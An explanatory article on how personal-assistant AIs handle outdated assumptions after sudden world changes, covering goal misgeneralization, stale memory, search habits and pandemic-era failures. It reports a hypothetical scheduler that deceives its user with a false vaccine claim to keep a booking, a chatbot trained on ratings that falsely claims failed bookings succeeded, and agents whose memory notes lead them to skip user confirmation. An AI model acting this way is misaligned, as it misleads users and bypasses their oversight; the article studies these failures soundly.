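# Personal assistant AI in unprecedented events: handling out-of-date assumptions

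## How a change in the world makes an assistant's plan wrong

A personal assistant is an AI system that plans and carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as bookings, messages, purchases and reminders. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, add that it converses in ordinary language and is meant to act as its user expects. In their example of a restaurant booking, the assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, looks through the calendar for clashes, searches the web, checks the options with the user and fills in the restaurant's web form.

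Nearly every step of that booking rests on a standing assumption, something the assistant takes to be true without checking it each time. The assistant assumes that restaurants are open, that people may sit together indoors, and that the friend is willing to come. Every assistant needs such assumptions, because confirming that dining out is legal before each reservation would make it slower than booking by phone.

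Most standing assumptions fail one at a time, as when a restaurant closes or a friend moves away. A pandemic, war or disaster can make dozens of them false within a week and keep them false for months. Changed conditions are lasting shifts like these, which statisticians call regime changes. An assistant may have no record of the shift because its model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It may also face distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training and those it meets in use. Changed conditions often cause distribution shift, but so can a new user who never eats out, even when the world hasn't changed.

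Suppose Alice has told her assistant to book dinner with Bob every second Friday. For a year the assistant has picked a restaurant they both like, reserved a table a few days ahead and put the dinner in her calendar, and Alice has stopped thinking about it. Then a pandemic begins in a week when a dinner is due on Friday. On Monday the assistant has not yet reserved a table, and Alice has not withdrawn the instruction. Restaurants are still taking reservations, so the booking would go through without an error message.

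It isn't obvious what Alice wants that Friday, and she may not know herself. Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant should avoid surprising its user and check in before doing something the user may not expect. Alice would expect the booking in an ordinary week, but this week she might be surprised if the assistant made a reservation or if it cancelled one without telling her.

### The misaligned scheduler

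*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that handles a change in the world especially badly. Before COVID-19, developers train an AI system to arrange Alice's social life. She usually meets her friends in restaurants. When she asks for a meeting with Bob, the system offers a table at Thai Noodle, and she accepts. The designers want the system to learn the goal "schedule Alice's meetings where she prefers", but her acceptances fit "schedule Alice's meetings in restaurants" just as well.

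When the pandemic arrives, the story splits into two versions. In the one the designers hoped for, the system asks whether Alice would like to meet in person or online, and it sets up a video call when she chooses that. In the other, it suggests Thai Noodle again. Alice refuses and asks for a video call, but the system answers that she has been missing the curry there and would enjoy herself more if she went. When she says she would rather not get sick, the system falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot get COVID. Alice has not heard this before, and she gives in.

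The case, including its dialogues, is hypothetical and is not evidence of what real systems did in 2020, but it has been widely retold. Gabriel and colleagues retell it in their chapter on safety, with a user who falls ill. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a catalogue of risks for people who draft technical standards, with an assistant that tries to persuade the user that the restaurant is safe. These retellings add no evidence because they all come from the same invented case. The case is useful because it illustrates a mechanism that researchers have reproduced in real, though much simpler, systems.

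### Two goals that fit the same training

The mechanism is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the right one throughout training. Shah and colleagues set two conditions. In the new situation, the system must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires, even if it takes some prompting or a little extra training to bring them out, and its behavior must fit a different goal. A scheduler that crashed in March 2020, or booked tables at random, would not be an example of goal misgeneralization. The definition concerns only behavior, so the system need not desire anything or explicitly represent a goal.

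A wrong goal can stay hidden through training because of fixed features, which are features of the world that never varied during that time. For the scheduler, the fixed feature was the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues name others, including the absence of a major world war and the cheapness of clean water in developed countries, and they doubt that designers can anticipate every kind of variety that training would need. The fact that models have now read a great deal about COVID-19 helps less than it seems to. If developers tuned an assistant only on booking tasks set in ordinary weeks, the absence of a pandemic was still a fixed feature for bookings.

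Correct feedback cannot reveal the wrong goal in such a case. On every evening before the pandemic, Alice wanted to be at a restaurant, so a system that aimed to get her to a restaurant and a system that aimed to satisfy her preferences would have proposed the same table and received the same thanks. Which goal a system learns then depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

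A few training cases that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a wrong goal that resembles it, may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A training case is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so such a case never gives a signal against the proxy.

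Suppose a share α of the training cases distinguishes the two goals, scores run from 0 to 1, and training can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary cases and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, so training can stop there whenever α ≤ ε. For example, the restaurant goal can survive training if one booking in a thousand is a pandemic booking and the tolerance is one percent. In use, a much larger share β of cases may distinguish the goals, and in a pandemic β could be close to 1. If the proxy policy loses more than C on each of these cases, its average loss exceeds βC.

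The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes only that training "may" produce an agent with the wrong goal when the training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals.

In experiments, AI systems have learned to rely on features that stayed constant in their training or prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a closer parallel to an assistant, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of exactly two unknowns before doing a sum. The constant feature was that every example required a question. When asked for 6 +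 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was in position A, and the models learned to pursue the position even though the training data was factually correct.

More varied training can fix this problem when someone knows what to vary. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples in a grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. One version trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Another version trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

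Faulty feedback can also produce similar dishonesty. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. Because users gave better ratings when the chatbot hid the error, improving the ratings is a natural first step. The scheduler's ratings were already correct, so its developer would need evidence from new situations instead.

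No one knows how common goal misgeneralization is in deployed assistants. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to display it, so the examples are little help in estimating how often it occurs. They suggest investigating this by varying fixed features in tests.

### Three faults behind one bad booking

If Alice's assistant books the table on Friday as usual, we cannot tell from the booking alone what went wrong. The assistant may not know about the pandemic, may know about it but fail to apply that knowledge, or may know about it and still pursue the old goal. Here, "know" means that the system has the information in its weights, its stored notes or the text it has been given. Each of these faults needs a different remedy, and a remedy for the wrong one will not help.

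Assistants often miss a change in the world even when they can search the web. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum was open, and it found that the museum was closed until October 2027. When they asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, the same model recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open. The full benchmark tests eight leading models on deaths and departures from office that occurred after each model's knowledge cutoff. With the models' own search tools and high reasoning effort, accuracy on deaths fell by a median of 27.5 points when the request did not mention the event. The information was available through search, but more than half of the failures occurred because the agent had not directly searched to see whether the fact had changed. Better access to news would do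 little for such an assistant unless it also had a reason to check.

An assistant can also recall a relevant fact when asked but fail to use it in a task. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences, with two questions for each. One asked for the fact directly, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. The other set a task in which the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best systems acted on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. Results were weakest for health and therapy, which is a concern for pandemic planning. Memory design made a large difference. Adding the memory system Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised the share from 16.3% to 54.6%.

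Part of the problem may be how models choose between old and new information. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that models can answer with an old value even when the update is in the conversation. In open-source models, the researchers could recover the new value from the network's internal state even when the model gave the old one. They traced the error to attention, the mechanism that weights earlier text, which favored the outdated entries. *STALE* (2026) describes an agent that recognized a user's move to Austin but still gave advice for Seattle. Such an assistant already has the new information, so a fix has to make it apply that information to its plan rather than supply more news.

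Both faults appear in *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests personal assistants in long-running simulations. Its largest category of failure includes cases where the assistant never retrieved a fact and cases where it read facts but did not combine them or retain them for later decisions. One system, Grok, failed most often at a later step, choosing or adjusting the action, which accounted for 47.7% of its classified failures.

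The scheduler knows about the pandemic and skillfully uses that information to pursue its old goal, a restaurant booking. Alice has told it in the conversation that she wants a video call and why, so a system that had merely overlooked the pandemic could have recovered at that point. One repeated offer of Thai Noodle would prove little, because models readily fall back on old values. The reply about vaccination is the decisive sign, because it addresses Alice's fear of illness in order to keep the booking. Giving the system more facts about the virus might only improve its arguments for the restaurant.

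No one has shown this full pattern in a working personal assistant, and the nearest experiments each lack a piece of it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When they swapped in a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent's past rewards, including these penalties, were among its inputs. Whether it therefore "knew" is debatable, since a skeptic could call this a failure to apply information.

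Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models from 2024 run a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions named a main goal, such as cutting emissions, and a temporary one to follow first, such as profit. When the time came to switch back, agents drifted from the main goal, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase had lasted. Some of this drift was inaction. The agents left old holdings unsold, much as an assistant might stop making restaurant bookings but leave the existing ones in place. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents were much steadier under pressure, but often took over the drift when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. In both studies the goals came from written instructions, whereas the scheduler's came from training, so the findings apply to the scheduler only by analogy.

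This suggests that designers could start with two faults: not knowing about a change, and not using what the assistant does know. Both have been measured in current assistants and will account for most of the bad bookings that anyone can now explain. There is less evidence that assistants pursue outdated goals, but this fault is harder to correct from outside because the assistant treats the user's objection as another obstacle to the booking. The proposed remedies are training in more varied conditions and systems that stay uncertain about what the user wants and defer to her when the possibilities differ on what to do.

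### Where the assumptions sit

Finding the fault also means finding where the assumption is stored, and Alice's assistant stores assumptions in several places. The least visible are in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The model learned that restaurants open on Fridays and that friends may share a table from text that ends at the cutoff, without anyone writing these assumptions down as rules. Neither Alice nor the assistant can edit the weights in the week of the outbreak, so current information has to come from outside the model and override what it learned.

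The assistant may have a note that Alice and Bob like a certain restaurant, and a calendar entry for Friday. Either can become a stale memory, a stored fact, preference or plan that was true when recorded but no longer holds. Other notes are too broad from the start. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents during trivial coding chores that there was no need to keep asking for confirmation. Across five models, 69 to 94% of the notes the agents then wrote stated a standing rule. In later simulations of high-stakes everyday tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with such notes skipped a needed check with the user in 79% of episodes, and Opus 4.7 did so in 58%. Without the notes, the rate was at most 2%. If Alice once said "just book it" on a busy afternoon, the resulting note could lead the assistant to act on an out-of-date Friday plan without checking with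 her.

The standing instruction is different because it belongs to Alice. It still clearly calls for dinner with Bob every second Friday, but it depended on a condition she never stated, that going out to dinner would be safe and pleasant, and that condition no longer holds. An assistant can defeat the instruction's purpose by following it exactly, yet it has no obvious authority to rewrite the instruction for her, and she may still want the dinner.

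Goals learned in training are the hardest to inspect. If training has produced a system that seeks restaurant bookings, that goal isn't written down anywhere, and the system's behavior in ordinary weeks doesn't reveal it. Goals can also be stored in memory, where people can at least read them. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, users asked for speed on one task. Depending on the model, between 77 and 99% of the resulting notes turned the request into a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 limited it to that task. Reading the notes is not a complete safeguard, though, because judgments of how broad a note was did not reliably predict how dangerously the agent would act on it.

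In Alice's week, the assumptions all become wrong at once, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. The assistant could learn about the outbreak from a search on Monday, but the note against asking would still be in its memory, and the instruction would still be due on Friday.

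## Recorded failures in the pandemic and later emergencies

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, many AI systems already in use, like Alice's assistant, were working from assumptions that no longer held. They predicted what shops had in stock, looked for fraudulent payments and bid for advertising space, and few were personal assistants. Their failures are still some of the best evidence of how sudden change affects a working system, partly because one company measured the damage and published the numbers.

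### Shopping systems in 2020

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, sends people called shoppers to collect orders from ordinary stores. The company can't see the shelves, so a machine-learning model predicts whether each item will be there when the shopper arrives. If the predicted chance is low, the app suggests that the customer pick a replacement. The model had learned from several weeks of items that shoppers marked as found or not found, and its predictions relied on the assumption that people would keep buying roughly as they had. In mid-March customers began to stockpile toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese.

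Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported for Fortune that the accuracy of Instacart's metric for items found in stores fell from 93% to 61%, then recovered to about 85% by June after a good deal of repair work. If these figures, which are Instacart's own, measure the share of correct predictions, errors rose from 7% to 39% and in June were still about twice as common as before the pandemic. The harm was mostly missing groceries and wasted trips to the store, and Instacart later wrote that the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock had risen sharply.

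Instacart's engineers learned of the problem from the falling metric. Every order tested the model's predictions, because a shopper went to the shelf and recorded what was there. Alice's dinner booking has no such test, since it goes through whether or not she still wants it. Testing the model on old data would not have helped Instacart, since, as Vanian points out, the model may have been working well on the data it was trained on.

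Instacart cut its training data to at most ten days, accepting less data so that it would be more recent, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* gives different figures, with the data cut from 30 days to one week, and sometimes to three days, and runs every hour instead of every two. The two reports may describe different stages of the work.

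Retraining is slow because a model needs many observations of the new conditions. Instacart describes a quicker measure for the meantime, which is to adjust a threshold. The app offers an item for sale only if the predicted chance of finding it is above this threshold. Raising it hides some items that are in the store, but sends fewer shoppers to empty shelves. A personal assistant could similarly act on its own less often until someone corrects its beliefs. It might need to do this fairly regularly, since Instacart also saw smaller spikes in cancelled orders during floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

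Other companies had similar trouble, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review, reported that bulk orders broke the automated inventory system of a firm that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India, because the system had never trained on such a spike. The account came from an executive at Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, and included no figure for lost sales or spoiled stock. The consultancy also said that automation was "in tailspin", while others told Heaven that their systems were just about holding up with some manual correction.

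Fraud detection held up better than later accounts suggest. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of Heaven's article, lists it among the systems that the pandemic had "flummoxed". But Featurespace, a company that detects credit card fraud, told Heaven that its AI had not been hit too badly. Buying expensive items and spending in new places raise suspicion, and people were doing less of both. Engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, not for bulk buying. Many assumptions still hold in a pandemic. Alice's assistant would still have the right phone number for Bob and the right idea of what she likes to eat, so it would be nearly useless if it threw out everything it knew in March 2020.

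The automated bidders that sellers use to advertise on Amazon are the systems in Heaven's article closest to an assistant that acts. Each time a page with ads loads, they decide how much of the seller's money to bid for the space, based on the viewer's likely value. Before the pandemic, shoppers took fast delivery for granted, but Nozzle, a London consultancy, found that promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked an ad would buy. A bidder that ignored delivery time could therefore spend money on customers who would buy elsewhere. Heaven reports no losses, and it was people at the consultancy who spotted the change.

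More data will not always fix such a system. Hollister notes in *Here's how to check in on your AI system* that a disruption can make a factor important that the designers never included, and someone must then redesign the system. For example, an assistant that ranks restaurants by cuisine, distance and price has no input for infection risk, however many recent bookings it learns from. Language models are more flexible because they can take in any information written as text, but a booking form still has fields only for a date, a time and the number of guests.

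Hollister advises having someone who understands the setting, rather than the software, ask which of a system's assumptions no longer hold in the crisis. Phrasee, whose software writes marketing copy, did something similar early in the pandemic. According to Heaven, it banned phrases such as "going viral" and "party wear", which had been harmless a few weeks before.

Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, attributed each of these failures to a signal that had stopped being reliable. They added that machine-learning systems were "not even good at noticing" such changes. They were judging the systems of 2020, most of which could not read the news. Current assistants can search the web, but *BlindToChange* found in its tests that they often don't check.

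Forecasts were of limited help. CSET notes that a widely used model of COVID-19 deaths failed repeatedly, partly because new policies kept changing both the number of infections and the data on them. The models that worked mostly predicted only five days ahead, which would have been enough to plan Alice's dinner on Friday but not a summer holiday.

A system can also react too readily to apparent news. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The US stock market lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. CSET partly blames analytics algorithms that rated the post as reliable, apparently without taking into account that no other reliable source had reported an explosion. An assistant that cancelled Alice's plans based on a single post would make the same mistake.

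### Voice assistants and the vaccine

Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa are more similar to Alice's assistant, and researchers tested them during the pandemic. In *Voice Assistants' Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine*, Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues (2023) had smartphone owners in the United States ask their assistants two questions in April 2021 and upload screenshots. Of the 466 users in the final analysis, 90% received a direct answer to "Is the COVID vaccine safe?", and 97% of those answers encouraged vaccination. When users asked "Should I get the COVID vaccine?", 93% received only a list of websites. None of the answers or website titles discouraged vaccination.

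The misaligned scheduler in the previous section wore down Alice's caution with a false claim about vaccines. The real assistants did not do this, and they mostly avoided making recommendations. A list of links doesn't much help someone who wants advice, but it is a fairly safe response from a system that may be out of date.

However, the study shows little about how assistants perform when conditions first change. It took place more than a year into the pandemic and four months after US regulators cleared the first vaccine, so the companies had already had time to prepare. It covered two questions, and 87% of the users had Siri. *Evaluating Voice Assistants' Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination in Portuguese* (Figueiredo, de Melo and Goes, 2022) also tested answers about vaccines, using questions from the World Health Organization's website.

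Neither study looked at reminders, bookings or opening hours. Some assistants must have kept reminding people about gym classes and office meetings during the lockdowns, but good evidence that this caused harm is lacking. There may have been little harm, because someone who hears a reminder for a class at a closed gym can ignore it, whereas an assistant that books and pays for the class acts before its user finds out.

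### The festival at Jurilovca

On the weekend of 5–6 September 2026, tourists from all over Romania arrived in Jurilovca, in Tulcea county, for a festival of Lipovan fish soup that was not taking place. It had been held in earlier years, but Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) reports that in 2026 the town hall had redirected the money to other needs. Some visitors told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that ChatGPT had confirmed the event. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes Ion as saying that he had also asked ChatGPT and received the "hallucinatory" answer that the festival was on that weekend.

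ChatGPT gave tourists advice based on the false assumption that a yearly event would happen again this year, and they decided to travel to Jurilovca because of it. The town hall discovered the problem when their coaches arrived. The tourists lost time and money, although Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports that they stayed in Jurilovca anyway.

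ChatGPT was only one cause, and it may not have been the main one. According to Maszol's *Bedőltek a ChatGPT-nek* (2026), travel agencies had been advertising trips to the festival on social media since early summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. None of them had called the town hall to ask whether the festival was taking place. When the town hall contacted them, some apologized and some stopped selling the trips, but others insisted they knew better than the organizers because the event was "on the internet". No one has counted how many visitors relied on ChatGPT, and the main reports are all based on the mayor's account.

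The reports also differ on the cause of the chatbot's error. Europa FM says that it gave the dates of the previous year's festival, 4–5 September 2025, which would be a plain case of out-of-date information. Maszol reports that ChatGPT said the festival was "this weekend" and, when the mayor asked how the mistake had happened, attributed it to commercial pages with titles like "Jurilovca Fish Soup Festival 2026", which websites generate automatically to sell trips. Those pages were false from the start rather than out of date. ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence, though, because a chatbot composes such an account afterwards and may have no access to what produced its first answer.

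It would also have been hard to find out that the festival was off. Europa FM writes that the local authorities had announced this, but in the statement quoted in *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (Brumă, 2026), the mayor reasons that the festival was not taking place because the town hall had not announced it. An assistant that searched for a cancellation notice might have found none, but plenty of pages selling trips. It would have done better to look for the organizer's announcement and to treat its absence as a reason to call the town hall. Lockdowns in 2020 were far easier to discover, because governments announced them and newspapers covered them widely.

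Jurilovca therefore involved an out-of-date assumption, but not an emergency. One event had lapsed for budget reasons, but the rest of the trip, including the roads and restaurants, was as the tourists expected. The case resembles the closed museum that Gemini recommended in *BlindToChange* more than it resembles a pandemic. It still shows that the error occurs outside tests and that people make it too.

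### Advice that was never true

Reports of AI travel mishaps often mix outdated advice with advice that was wrong from the start. Advice is outdated if it would have been right at some earlier date. "The festival is in early September" would be outdated if the chatbot was relying on the previous year's event. Chatbots that denied the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also gave outdated answers. But climbers who planned a 2026 climb of Mount Shasta, in California, with Gemini received advice that had never been true.

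Some cases from the pandemic are easy to misclassify in the same way. Sossenheimer and colleagues cite a study which found that 52% of Alexa's answers to common questions about pregnancy were not based on evidence. The study took place during the pandemic, but nothing suggests that the pandemic made those answers worse.

The difference matters because a search for recent changes can correct outdated advice but may turn up nothing if the advice was never true, since there was no change to report. The assistant then needs better evidence for the original claim, or it should admit that it doesn't know.

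### What the incident record leaves out

The table sets out what each system did when its assumption failed.

| Case | False assumption | Advised or acted | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart, 2020 | Customers will buy as they did in recent weeks | Advised customers on what was in stock | Missing items and cancelled orders | Engineers, from a falling metric |
| Sauce supplier, 2020 | Orders will stay within their past range | Managed inventory; unclear whether it placed orders | Broken predictions, cost unknown | Probably the company, which sought help |
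| Featurespace, 2020 | Unusual mid-priced purchases may be fraud | Flagged payments | None reported | Its engineers |
| Amazon ad bidders, 2020 | Delivery time matters little to buyers | Acted, by bidding sellers' money | Possible wasted spending | A consultancy |
| ChatGPT and Jurilovca, 2026 | A yearly festival will take place again | Advised tourists | Wasted trips | The town hall, when coaches arrived |

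There appears to be no well-documented case of a personal assistant carrying out a scheduled action that had become harmful because the world had changed. The ad bidders acted on their own, but businesses used them, and no one reported a loss.

This is weak evidence that assistants are safe. Voice assistants had little opportunity to fail in this way in 2020, because they mostly followed simple commands, searched the web and answered questions. Assistants that make bookings and payments on their own are newer and have not yet been through a shock as broad as the first lockdowns.

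Failures since then may also have gone unreported. Jurilovca made the news because hundreds of people arrived in a small place on the same day and its mayor wrote about it on Facebook. If an assistant sends one couple to a closed restaurant, they lose an evening and perhaps a deposit, and they may well blame the restaurant. Alice might blame herself, since the standing instruction was hers. If she caught the virus at dinner, she probably couldn't be sure she had caught it there, let alone trace it to a booking her assistant made on Monday. The company that runs the assistant has the logs, but the booking looks like a success in them. Instacart's figures are public only because it chose to share them with a reporter.

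Databases of AI incidents inherit these gaps when they draw on news coverage, and they can add new errors. *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has an AI-generated summary that puts the number of tourists in the thousands. Europa FM does too, but Tescan and Brumă write of hundreds, and Digi24 mentions 10 to 15 coaches as well as private cars. Fifteen coaches with fifty seats each would carry 750 people. The OECD summary also attributes the incident to "ChatGPT and other AI systems" and omits the travel agencies. It calls the harm indirect, but the next sentence justifies the label "AI Incident" by saying that the system "directly led to" it. Anyone who counts such entries to estimate how often assistants fail is relying on summaries that may be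 less careful than the local news.

To estimate the failure rate, one would need to know how many scheduled actions assistants carried out after conditions changed, and how many of those actions users would have stopped if asked. Developers are best placed to find out. They could count the bookings their assistants made in the affected area in the week after a lockdown or an evacuation order, and ask a sample of users whether they had still wanted those bookings.

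## When to look up current facts instead of relying on training

An assistant can get facts newer than its training in four ways. The simplest is to read the date, which developers usually put in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The assistant can also search the web when something triggers a search. Official feeds, such as a weather service's warnings or a health authority's notices, arrive without a request, but only on subjects the developer chose in advance. Finally, the user may mention the news, though Alice may not, because she has stopped thinking about her dinners with Bob.

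Search provides by far the widest range of current facts, but an assistant that can search doesn't always do so. Live search costs money and makes the user wait, so most products decide for each request whether to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that automated routing systems decide based on signals in the prompt and its context, and that companies don't disclose how.

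Anthropic publishes some of Claude's instructions. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time, gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, and tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify without search. But *System prompts* explains that Anthropic publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders can't read the instructions that apply when Claude can search.

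### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, and Fortune (2026) reported it the same day. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it within hours of the raid.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and denied both the invasion and Maduro's capture. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it blamed the user's "confusion" on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that credible reporting did not support the premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". That phrase showed that the answer was out of date, but the rest implied that someone had misled the user. Claude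 and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

The Tow Center disagreed with Wired's description of the wrong answers as "expected behavior". Wired's reasoning was that a model's training data ends at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. On 5 January, the Tow Center's researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone can't explain the first answer. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched. They called the failure a product defect because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search on its own when a question needs it.

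The Tow Center's argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish what changed between the two answers. Marcus found that the problem was gone a couple of hours after Barrett's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand. News coverage had also grown, which might have made a search more likely. In a test published around 5 January, Republic World (2026) found that ChatGPT still rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. These were small tests by journalists, and the wording and model versions may have differed.

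Wired and the Tow Center partly explain different things. The model had no record of the raid because of its training cutoff, and it answered anyway because it didn't search. A developer can't quickly move the cutoff but can change when the product searches. Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past also does little to help Alice, who never sees the assumptions behind a booking.

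According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT denied that the 2024 shooting at a Trump rally had happened five hours after it took place, but answered accurately by the next day. Just after Joe Biden left the presidential race, ChatGPT said he was still running, then corrected this within an hour.

### What models know about the date and their own cutoff

Telling the model today's date and having it search for anything after its training cutoff works only if the model uses the date and can estimate that cutoff.

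van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the year in two ways. They asked for the year directly, and they also gave the model openings such as "In 2021 there" and looked at the verb it was likely to produce next. "Was" places 2021 in the past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The implied current year is the first one for which the past tense is less likely than the other two together.

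When the prompt named a different year, the model's stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year did so in only 1.7%. Further training on data with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. These were fairly small open models, and the study did not test whether verb choice predicts planning mistakes. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that including today's date in the prompt will make a model treat what it learned in training as old.

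Models are also unreliable judges of what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in a given month. One version of each question asked the model to choose a value, and another also asked whether it knew the value or was guessing. The accuracy score counted only facts that could not be answered by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 got 76% of these right, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. An assistant that underrates its knowledge like this will run some unnecessary searches, which is a fairly minor mistake.

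Llama-3.3-70B made the more dangerous error. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. Meta, its developer, gives the cutoff as December 2023. An assistant built on this model that searched only for events after the official cutoff would rely on guesses for about two and a half years of economic data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a different mismatch, in which models give too early a cutoff but invent events from long after their training ended. Several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add data at different stages of training.

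GPT-5 was better at recognizing where its knowledge ended. On facts from after that point, its accuracy was 33%, close to the 27% expected from guessing, and it labeled essentially all of those answers as guesses. But every question in that test named a month, which the model could compare with its cutoff. A request such as "Book dinner with Bob" has no date to indicate that the model's knowledge may be out of date.

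### How often assistants search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, but it often chose "not enough information" without searching.

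Many of the news questions contained a clue such as "2025" or "recent". Without one, GPT-5 mini's search rate fell from 98% to 82%, Grok's from 99% to 77%, and Mistral's from 34% to 2%. The comparison is rough because the researchers classified the clues afterwards, and some models, but not GPT-5 mini, were told to search sparingly. It still suggests that assistants may search too rarely when following standing instructions, which rarely contain words like "latest" or "today".

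Products also differ in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. To test how much of this difference came from instructions, the researchers swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, but with o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169. Instructions make a difference, but they don't override a model's own tendency. In chats that ChatGPT users donated to the study, questions about travel led to searches more often than questions about health. That is a problem in a pandemic, when an assistant needs current health information even to plan a dinner.

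Searching every time has drawbacks too. On the prompts where each model chose to search, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that six models tended to call tools even when they needed none. Their benchmark covers tools in general, so it doesn't contradict the finding that some products search too little, but it suggests that simply increasing the rate of tool use will produce many unnecessary calls.

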